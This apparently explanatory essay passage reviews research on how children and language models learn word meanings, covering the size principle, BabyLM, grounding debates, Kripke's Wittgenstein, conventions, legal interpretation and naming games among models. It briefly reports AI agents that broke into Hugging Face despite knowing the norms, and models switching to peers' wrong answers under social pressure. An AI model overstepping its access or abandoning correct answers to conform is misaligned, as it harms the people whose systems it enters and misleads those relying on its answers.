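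Xu and Tenenbaum also tested whether people make this distinction. Some participants saw three examples that a teacher had chosen. Others saw one example, picked two more themselves and learned that they were right. Everyone ended up with three examples of the same narrow kind, but those who had picked their own extended the word more widely. Lewis and Frank (2016) repeated the experiment five times, and the effect seems to be real but modest. When they pooled their results with the original ones, they estimated a difference of about half a standard deviation, roughly a third of what Xu and Tenenbaum had first found with adults.

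Whether a model's training gives it this inference depends on what the training scores. Developers fine-tune a model on requests and replies, and for any rule that the model might learn,

P(request, reply | rule) = P(request | rule) × P(reply | request, rule).

The size principle comes from the first factor, the probability of choosing this example under the rule. Fine-tuning often scores only the reply, which leaves just the second factor. If all the requests are in English, a Bayesian learner that scores only the replies gets no evidence that the rule applies only to English. This may be one reason InstructGPT followed some instructions in other languages after training almost entirely on English, though that result has other explanations.

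Ignoring the choice of examples was sensible in that case. OpenAI's requests were in English mainly because its labellers and users wrote in English, not because the company wanted to show that the rule applied only to English. But a user who puts three examples in a prompt has probably chosen them to show what they mean. A model could have learned to take account of this in pretraining, which scores its predictions of every word. When a text lists a few members of a category, a model that uses them to narrow down the category will predict the next member better.

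### The number game

Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, tested whether models make this inference from examples in a prompt. In their task, a computer program produces numbers up to 100 according to an unknown rule. If it has produced 2, 16 and 4, the rule could be even numbers or powers of two, but only the first would allow 12. The range contains 50 even numbers and 7 powers of two, so if the two rules start out equally likely, the three examples favour powers of two by (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1. People usually prefer the narrower rule in such cases, and their preference gets stronger with more examples.

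The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 146 sets of numbers. Given only the task, the models showed little sign of the size principle and mostly predicted that the program would produce whatever number they were asked about. Llama answered "yes" 85 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people. A similar task with cities gave much the same result.

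GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's when the prompt listed the properties of each number, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. GPT-4o could already identify nearly all these properties but needed prompting to use them. Two worked examples showing how to reason about such properties also helped it. The smaller models improved less consistently. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that models can favour the narrower rule once the possible rules are made explicit, whereas people come up with the rules themselves. Unlike many current models, none of the five was trained to reason at length before answering, so newer models may do better without this help.

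### New names for old objects

Neural networks do not automatically acquire children's other biases either. In *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks* (2020), Kanishk Gandhi and Brenden Lake trained networks to match each input symbol with its own output symbol, and held back some pairs. A child shown a new input would probably choose an unused output, but the networks favoured outputs they had already used. This happens because each step of standard training raises the probability of the correct output and lowers the probability of the others, so an output that is never correct in training only becomes less likely.

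More recent results depend on the model's training data. *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* describes earlier work in which models trained on images and spoken words reliably matched a new word to a new object. Models that connect images with written words have given mixed results. According to *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), small language models trained only on transcripts of speech to children did not develop mutual exclusivity. They learned to use repeated words to keep track of what a speaker was referring to.

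A child who learns that cups share a shape, and that balls do too, may develop a shape bias by concluding that things with the same name generally have the same shape. Psychologists call this kind of general conclusion an overhypothesis. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports training small language models on text about invented objects, in which shape was the only property that objects with the same name always shared. On a test of 1,040 items that measured memory and generalisation separately, the models remembered particular objects but had not learned the general conclusion. The models had at most 25.6 million parameters, so the result doesn't show what much larger models can learn.

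Larger models trained on both images and text do respond to shape. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with people: Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B, Molmo 2 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers generated pictures of 90 things, each with a made-up name. Some were familiar, such as a chair, some were hybrids, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and some resembled nothing that exists. The researchers then altered the pictures in up to 20 steps, for example by removing parts, bending the shape or changing the colour.

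In one test, models saw a picture labelled with a made-up name, along with several other captioned pictures, and then had to name an altered version of it. They used the new name most often for things that resembled nothing real and least often for familiar things. When the prompt called a chair a "blomwich", for example, they tended to keep calling it a chair. Tür and colleagues compare this with mutual exclusivity in children. It could also reflect the same conflict between habit and instruction that appeared when models had to answer multiple-choice questions with Roman numerals.

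In another test, models and 30 people rated from 1 to 7 whether the original and altered pictures could both have the new name. Both the models and the people gave the lowest ratings when parts were missing or added, and colour changes had little effect on most models' ratings. But the models extended the names much further than people did. After ten steps of removing parts or bending the shape, people's ratings averaged below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6.

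Some of this generosity came from a general tendency to agree. Qwen2-VL gave a rating of 6, meaning that it agreed, to 30 per cent of pairs of completely different objects. Llama's 85 per cent of "yes" answers in the number game may have a similar cause. The image generators also introduced errors, and the researchers judged 18 per cent of a sample of the altered pictures to be faulty. But people and models saw the same pictures, so these errors wouldn't explain the whole difference.

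Training can sometimes give a model a skill it lacks. People who learn that "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times" can usually work out that "dax fep" means three red circles. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Marco Baroni gave people a few examples from a similar invented language, and they interpreted new combinations correctly about four times in five. Lake and Baroni then trained an ordinary neural network on a long series of such languages, changing what the words meant from one to the next. The network had to learn each language from a few examples, and it eventually did about as well as people and made similar errors. It still failed when the answers had to be longer than any in its training.

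### A hundred million words

Children learn from far less language than models do. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The larger limit is roughly what a child hears by early adolescence. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that current models typically train on trillions of words. One trillion words is 10,000 times the competition's larger limit.

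Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report the most recent published results in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. The organisers let models reread their data only about ten times, since no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times. The most popular approach was to arrange the training text in a helpful order, such as from simple to complex. The most effective entries instead changed the model's architecture or what it had to predict. More computation did not always give better results.

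The first challenge had already shown that a model can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who include the organisers, add that the models did not learn it in a way that is plausible for a human mind. The training text wasn't very childlike either. About 29 million of the 100 million words that the organisers provide are speech involving children, and much of the rest comes from film subtitles, children's stories and a simplified version of Wikipedia.

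Charpentier and colleagues also found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the parts of a network that make this possible developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least about twenty times the competition's limit. A model may therefore need far more language than a child ever hears before it can learn a new word from one sentence, as the children did with "chromium". After that, it can learn any number of new words this way.

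### Video from one child

Children also see and touch the things people talk about. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much this could help a simple learner. They used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which covered about 1 per cent of his waking life. They trained a neural network to match video frames with transcripts of what people were saying at that moment. The network began with no knowledge of language and none of the biases described above.

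The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures from the child's own surroundings. It picked the right one 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was 35 per cent on unfamiliar photographs of objects against plain backgrounds. So a learner can connect some common words with objects just by noticing what appears together, but the network extended those words to new examples much less well than a child does. The network also had help from the child, who chose where to look and what to pick up, and from his parents, who often talked about what he was doing.

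A child can test a guess about a word by acting on it, for example by bringing a tray and finding out whether it was the right one. Parents also correct mistakes, although Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found in 1970 that they mostly corrected untrue statements and let bad grammar pass. A language model gets far more correction in pretraining, which compares each of its predictions with the actual next word. But this comparison shows only what someone wrote next, not whether the model would act correctly on a request that used the word.

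Adding images, conversation or correction to a small language model's training has not yet closed the gap. The third BabyLM Challenge had a track for models trained on both text and images, which remained difficult to train. It also introduced a track in which a larger model could act as a teacher. In the organisers' own version, a small model completed pieces of text, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the completions to make them more grammatical, coherent and relevant, and the small model then trained on the rewrites. Some entries did better, but scores were generally higher in the ordinary 100-million-word track. According to *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make a small model communicate well.

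This is weak evidence about children, because a language model that rewrites sentences is a poor substitute for a parent. It has no information about what the small model's sentences were meant to express, and the two models share no surroundings that their sentences could describe. BabyLM has since merged images and interaction into its main tracks, so entrants can use them wherever they help. The 2026 challenge also adds a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

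### Can text alone carry meaning?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model trained only on text could not learn meaning, however much text it was given. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to convey by them, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains the words but not what the speaker intends to convey.

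Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict what each will say. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them, which works well enough for small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't work out what would help.

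Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a connection with objects can't be all there is to meaning, since "justice" and "unicorn" are meaningful although nobody can point to either. On their view, much of a concept's meaning is its role among other concepts, such as how "justice" relates to "fairness", "law" and "punishment". People's writing reflects these relations, so a model can learn them from text, and its internal states may come to be related in similar ways.

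Current language models give sensible answers to questions about bears and sticks, so Bender and Koller's bear example underestimated what a system could learn from text. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the octopus had only two people's messages, whereas a language model has read many accounts of bears. Today's assistants have usually also learned from pictures and from people's ratings. Bender and Koller could also accept that the answers are useful and still deny that the model understands them. Their definition requires a link to something outside language, so good answers alone can't show that the model understands.

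A learner with nothing but text could know every relation between "left", "right" and other words and still not know which side each word refers to. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" in everything ever written. The new texts would describe most people as left-handed and the heart as slightly to the right, and they would be as consistent with one another as the old ones. Showing the learner which side is "left" in a single case would settle "right" and everything connected with the two words.

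Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested something like this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They used grids made of text characters to show language models what a few words meant, such as "left", then tested the models on related words, such as "right". Small models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 often got the related words right. It had evidently learned from text how directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid. The grids were text, though. A robot asked to pick up the mug on the left would also need a camera and some way to determine whose left the speaker meant.

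## What do human communities add to meaning that a trained model may lack?

If someone asks a robot for the mug on the left and it brings the wrong one, the person can say so, and the two can settle whether "left" meant the person's left or the robot's. People correct one another like this all the time. Some philosophers think this practice makes some uses of a word right and others wrong. If so, a model could learn everything in the written record of a language and still lack something its speakers have.

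### Whose agreement makes an answer correct

In Saul Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts the sceptic's conclusion that no fact about a person makes it true that they mean plus rather than quus, and asks instead when people are entitled to say that someone means plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* retells Kripke's example of a customer who hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer counts aloud to five and hands over an apple at each number. Each can say that the other means five by "five" because they use the word alike, and the sale depends on their doing so. If a customer thought that 68 + 57 was 5, others would soon stop accepting that the customer meant plus.

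According to *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke holds that to count as meaning addition, a person must agree with the community often enough, especially on simple sums, and any wrong answers must look like slips in the shared procedure rather than bizarre ones. The community can therefore say that Smith, who always forgets to carry, means addition but gets it wrong.

A Robinson Crusoe who had been alone since birth could judge his use of words only by his own confidence. If he felt sure that "green" applied to a blue stone, nobody could correct him, and there would be no difference between being right and seeming right to himself.

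Simon Blackburn objected that a community is in the same position as a lone speaker, since whatever seems right to all its members is right by its own standard. Its members will also add only finitely many numbers, so some version of quus, rather than addition, fits everything they would all do. Crispin Wright (1984) describes a similar argument that a community can support a thin distinction between correct and incorrect use, but does no better than a lone speaker at securing a meaning that settles every case in advance. Blackburn added that a lone speaker such as Crusoe could check today's use of a sign against the marks he made last year.

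Defenders of the community have replied in different ways. John McDowell thinks the problem comes from assuming that a rule always needs an interpretation, whereas a person trained in the custom of using signposts simply follows them. Paul Horwich holds that an individual means by a word whatever it means in their community, so the individual can be wrong even if the community can't. Claudine Verheggen puts less weight on the majority. She holds that a speaker must have talked with somebody about a world they share, because that is how people learn that they could be mistaken.

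Verheggen's reply seems the most useful, because it brings in the things people talk about. If a whole country forgot to carry when adding, its shopkeepers would calculate that two boxes of 19 apples each held 28 in total, then open the boxes and count 38. Blackburn's objection is strong against the idea that agreement makes an answer true, but much weaker against the idea that people who talk to one another can find and correct mistakes, including ones they all make.

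### Conventions that learners can extend

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis explained how people can come to agree on the use of words without making an agreement. Suppose a phone call cuts out and both people want to continue. If both ring back, they get an engaged tone, and if neither does, the call doesn't resume. If the original caller rang back last time, both expect that to happen again and act accordingly. Roughly, a regularity is a convention when nearly everyone in a group follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do, and when a different regularity would also have worked. All of this must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

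Conventions can differ between groups in similar conditions. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites a survey of more than 300 Indian villages where landowners and labourers shared the harvest. Almost everyone within a village split the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

A convention for old cases doesn't by itself settle new ones. Lewis pointed out that any precedent resembles a new situation in countless ways, so it helps people coordinate only because they tend to notice the same resemblance. To extend a convention to new cases in the same way, members of a community need shared inductive biases as well as a shared history.

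Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith showed in 2008 how a language can come to fit the biases of its learners. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes their experiment, which began with 27 random strings of letters assigned to 27 pictures. The pictures combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. The first participant studied about half of this language and then typed a name for every picture. Those answers became the language the next participant learned, and so on down a chain of ten people.

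The first participant could not work out the names of unseen pictures, because the names were random. Later participants often guessed them correctly. In the first experiment, this was because the languages lost most of their words, until one word might cover everything that moved in the same way. In the second, the researchers removed duplicate names before passing a language on. The names then developed parts, such as a beginning that showed the colour and an ending that showed the movement, which people could combine to name pictures they had never seen. No participant was trying to improve the language. As *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* explains, a change lasts only if the next learner picks it up, so a language gradually becomes easier to learn.

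When a language has been passed down through generations of learners, examples still underdetermine its rules, but new learners guess right because earlier learners with similar biases made the same guesses. This may partly explain why children need so few examples. A reward specification usually has no such history. A developer writes it, perhaps revises it a few times, and uses it to train a network whose biases may be quite unlike the developer's.

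The participants in the 2008 experiment were adults who already had a language, and they never used the new one to talk to anybody. According to *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity*, later experiments combined this kind of transmission with communication between partners, and the languages again became more structured and easier to learn.

### Elms, beeches and water

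Speakers also rely on one another for what their words refer to. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses the same case. If someone like Putnam points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when this speaker says it. The speaker defers to experts on which trees are beeches.

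Experts can misapply a word too. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth would have called a glass of XYZ "water", and every expert would have agreed. They would have been mistaken, because their word referred to the liquid in their own rivers, which was H₂O.

A whole community can therefore misapply a word like "water", which answers part of Blackburn's objection. This answer doesn't extend easily to "brief", "helpful" or "vehicle". Scientists can't discover what a vehicle really is, so people who disagree about a new case need another way to settle it.

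### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed such a disagreement in 1958. A rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart said that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of cases that the word alone doesn't decide, where a judge has to consider what the law ought to achieve.

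Lon Fuller replied in the same year that the word doesn't settle the core cases either. In his example, local patriots want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is doubtful whether the rule forbids this one. Later discussions often add an ambulance that drives in to reach someone who has collapsed. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, has nodded off upright on a bench. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Only the first is sleeping, but the second is surely closer to what the rule was meant to stop.

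Fuller was right that people interpret even simple rules by considering their purpose. But a purpose can be as unclear as a word. The park rule might allow an electric delivery van if its purpose is to keep the park quiet, but not if its purpose is to keep children safe. A supporter of Hart can add that people need to know in advance what a rule forbids, and they can't if any official may set aside its words by appealing to a purpose.

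A court can settle the matter anyway. Suppose a warden fines the driver of an electric van and the driver appeals. A judge hears both sides, decides whether the van broke the rule, and gives reasons. Under a system of precedent, later courts follow that decision in similar cases, so the next driver knows whether the rule applies to them. A higher court can overturn the decision, and the council can amend the rule to exempt ambulances. Text can't do these things by itself, because every added clause needs someone to apply it. When a court decides a case that the council never thought about, it creates an answer that nobody had intended, as the organisers of the chess tournament did with the knocked-over pieces.

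In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a reward function to an incomplete contract. Contracts have gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, writing down every possibility costs too much, and a court couldn't verify some of what they care about. If someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, their contract won't mention a vase in the way. The worker walks round it because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can fill gaps by working out what those outside norms would require.

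Language models now have much of the knowledge needed to fill in the implied terms of an instruction, as anyone can check by asking one about the vase. That knowledge may not be enough, though, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face knew norms that they didn't follow. A worker who ignores an implied term may face a complaint, lose the job or have to pay damages, so the community both supplies the term and gives the worker a reason to follow it.

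### A constitution without a court

Some developers have written rules for their models and used another model to apply them. In Anthropic's original method, a model judges which of two replies better follows a principle from the constitution, and its judgments provide the training signal. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the judging model interprets rules as a court does, but without a court's constraints. The method doesn't require it to follow its earlier decisions, and nobody hears appeals. American courts can also strike down a rule that is too vague to guide anyone, as the Supreme Court did in 1971 with a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies.

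Researchers turned an early version of Claude's constitution into 56 rules and had five open-weight models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85 per cent of conversations. The judges were Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, so newer models might agree more.

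He and colleagues then tried two remedies from law. The first was to give all five models the same principle of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or in light of its purpose. This usually made the models' judgements more consistent, though the extent varied by rule.

The second was to rewrite the rules. One model read each rule under 12 different principles of interpretation, and another model revised the wording until the 12 readings agreed more often. If a share *p* of the readings find that a reply complies, their disagreement is

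*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 when they all agree, about 0.41 when one of the 12 dissents, and 1 when they split evenly. For a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity, the average over 5,000 new conversations fell from 0.337 to 0.016. The second figure is what we would get if all 12 readings agreed in about 96 per cent of conversations and one dissented in the rest.

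Some of this agreement came from changing what the rule required. One original rule told the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revision only forbids promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new rule, but it is hard to say whether it satisfies the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a developer who wanted the model to speak out against cruelty would no longer have a rule requiring it. He et al. acknowledge that consistent judgements may not match what the rule's author intended. A single model produced all 12 readings, so an error it made every time would also have counted as agreement, which is a small-scale version of Blackburn's objection.

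### Does a model belong to the community?

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may refer to things in the way that Putnam referred to beeches. They imagine Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, though it was Kurt Gödel who proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano even though everything of substance he believes about the man is wrong. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing. Luke differs from the ants because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, and a model trained on the sentence got the name in the same way.

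This also answers the complaint that a model learns only from strings of symbols, because the strings have a history that connects them to things, whether or not the learner knows it. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model refers depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers, and they leave open whether it does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reply in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that getting a word from other people isn't enough. Kripke himself held that a speaker must also intend to use a name as those people did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that speakers may need such an intention, but argue that it can't be very demanding, since young children refer to things without being able to explain what they are doing.

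Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that models have even a minimal intention to go along with other speakers. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. That is true only at the network's input. Later layers combine each word with its surroundings, so the internal state for "bat" differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Their other main reason is that training aims only at predicting the next piece of text. This is harder to assess, because predicting what people write may require a model to represent what they are trying to say, and it isn't clear what else the intention would involve.

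Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model may not extend words as people intend. Luke refers to Peano despite being wrong about him, and a model could likewise refer to elms while calling half of them beeches. But membership in the language community would mean that the model was making a mistake about elms, rather than correctly using a private word.

### Corrections that last

Members of a community also change how they use words when others correct them. A deployed model can do this within a conversation, but its weights normally stay fixed between training runs. If a user explains that "brief" means two sentences, the model can apply that meaning for the rest of the conversation, but the next user has to explain it again. A court's decision about one van, by contrast, also applies to later vans. Benchmarks are fixed too, so they aren't adjusted for new kinds of answers.

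Over a longer period, people do correct models by rating their replies and complaining about them, and developers train the next version on this feedback. Anagnou and Salge count this as a kind of social maintenance, their term for a group's reactions keeping a pattern of behaviour in place. They also see a difference from the human case, because in fine-tuning the developer supplies both the reward and the model's only stake in getting it, whereas a dog trained with treats already wants food. After deployment, the model keeps the habit without receiving the reward.

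Some of these habits resemble a concern for other people's opinions. In one experiment that Anagnou and Salge discuss, researchers asked models questions they could answer correctly, but first told them that every other participant had given the same wrong answer. The models often switched to that answer, though they may simply have taken the others' answers as evidence. A second experiment used questions with no right answer, and five of the six models gave in to their peers more when the vote was public or would count in a performance review. The peers were lines of text that couldn't approve or object, so the models had inherited the human response without the group that normally maintains it.

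### Naming games among models

Models can also form a group of their own. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a game in randomly chosen pairs. Both players chose a name from the same ten letters, and each gained 100 points if the names matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each player had a record of its last five games but had no information that it belonged to a larger group.

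Groups of each of the four models tested (three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) settled on a single name without any player trying to make the whole group agree. Three of the models did so within about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 also reached agreement.

However, the groups' choice of letter was biased. In a version with only Q and M, players based on Llama 3.1 began with no significant preference. After two failures, a player that had tried M and then Q chose M 85 per cent of the time, while a player that had tried Q and then M chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this pushed groups towards M, although testing a single model on its first move would not have revealed the bias.

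The researchers also added players that always used the rival name. In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name even without such players.

Anagnou and Salge describe a follow-up which found that groups above a certain size always settled on the same word if they reached agreement. This threshold ranged from two players to around ten thousand. To study such large groups, the researchers replaced the live models with simulated players that chose words using probabilities recorded from the models. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) used the same method. A word that groups always settle on isn't a norm by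 Anagnou and Salge's definition, which requires that similar groups be able to end up with different norms. On this point, Lewis requires only that another word would have worked if everyone had used it. But he also requires common knowledge, which players can't have if they don't know that the group exists.

The experimenters also gave the players a reason to agree by awarding points for it. Anagnou and Salge therefore think these games show that models can sustain a convention, but not which conventions they would form without an explicit payoff. The convention existed only in the players' records of recent games, and the models' weights didn't change. The letters also didn't stand for anything, so the players never had to decide whether a name covered something new, as the judge had to with the van.
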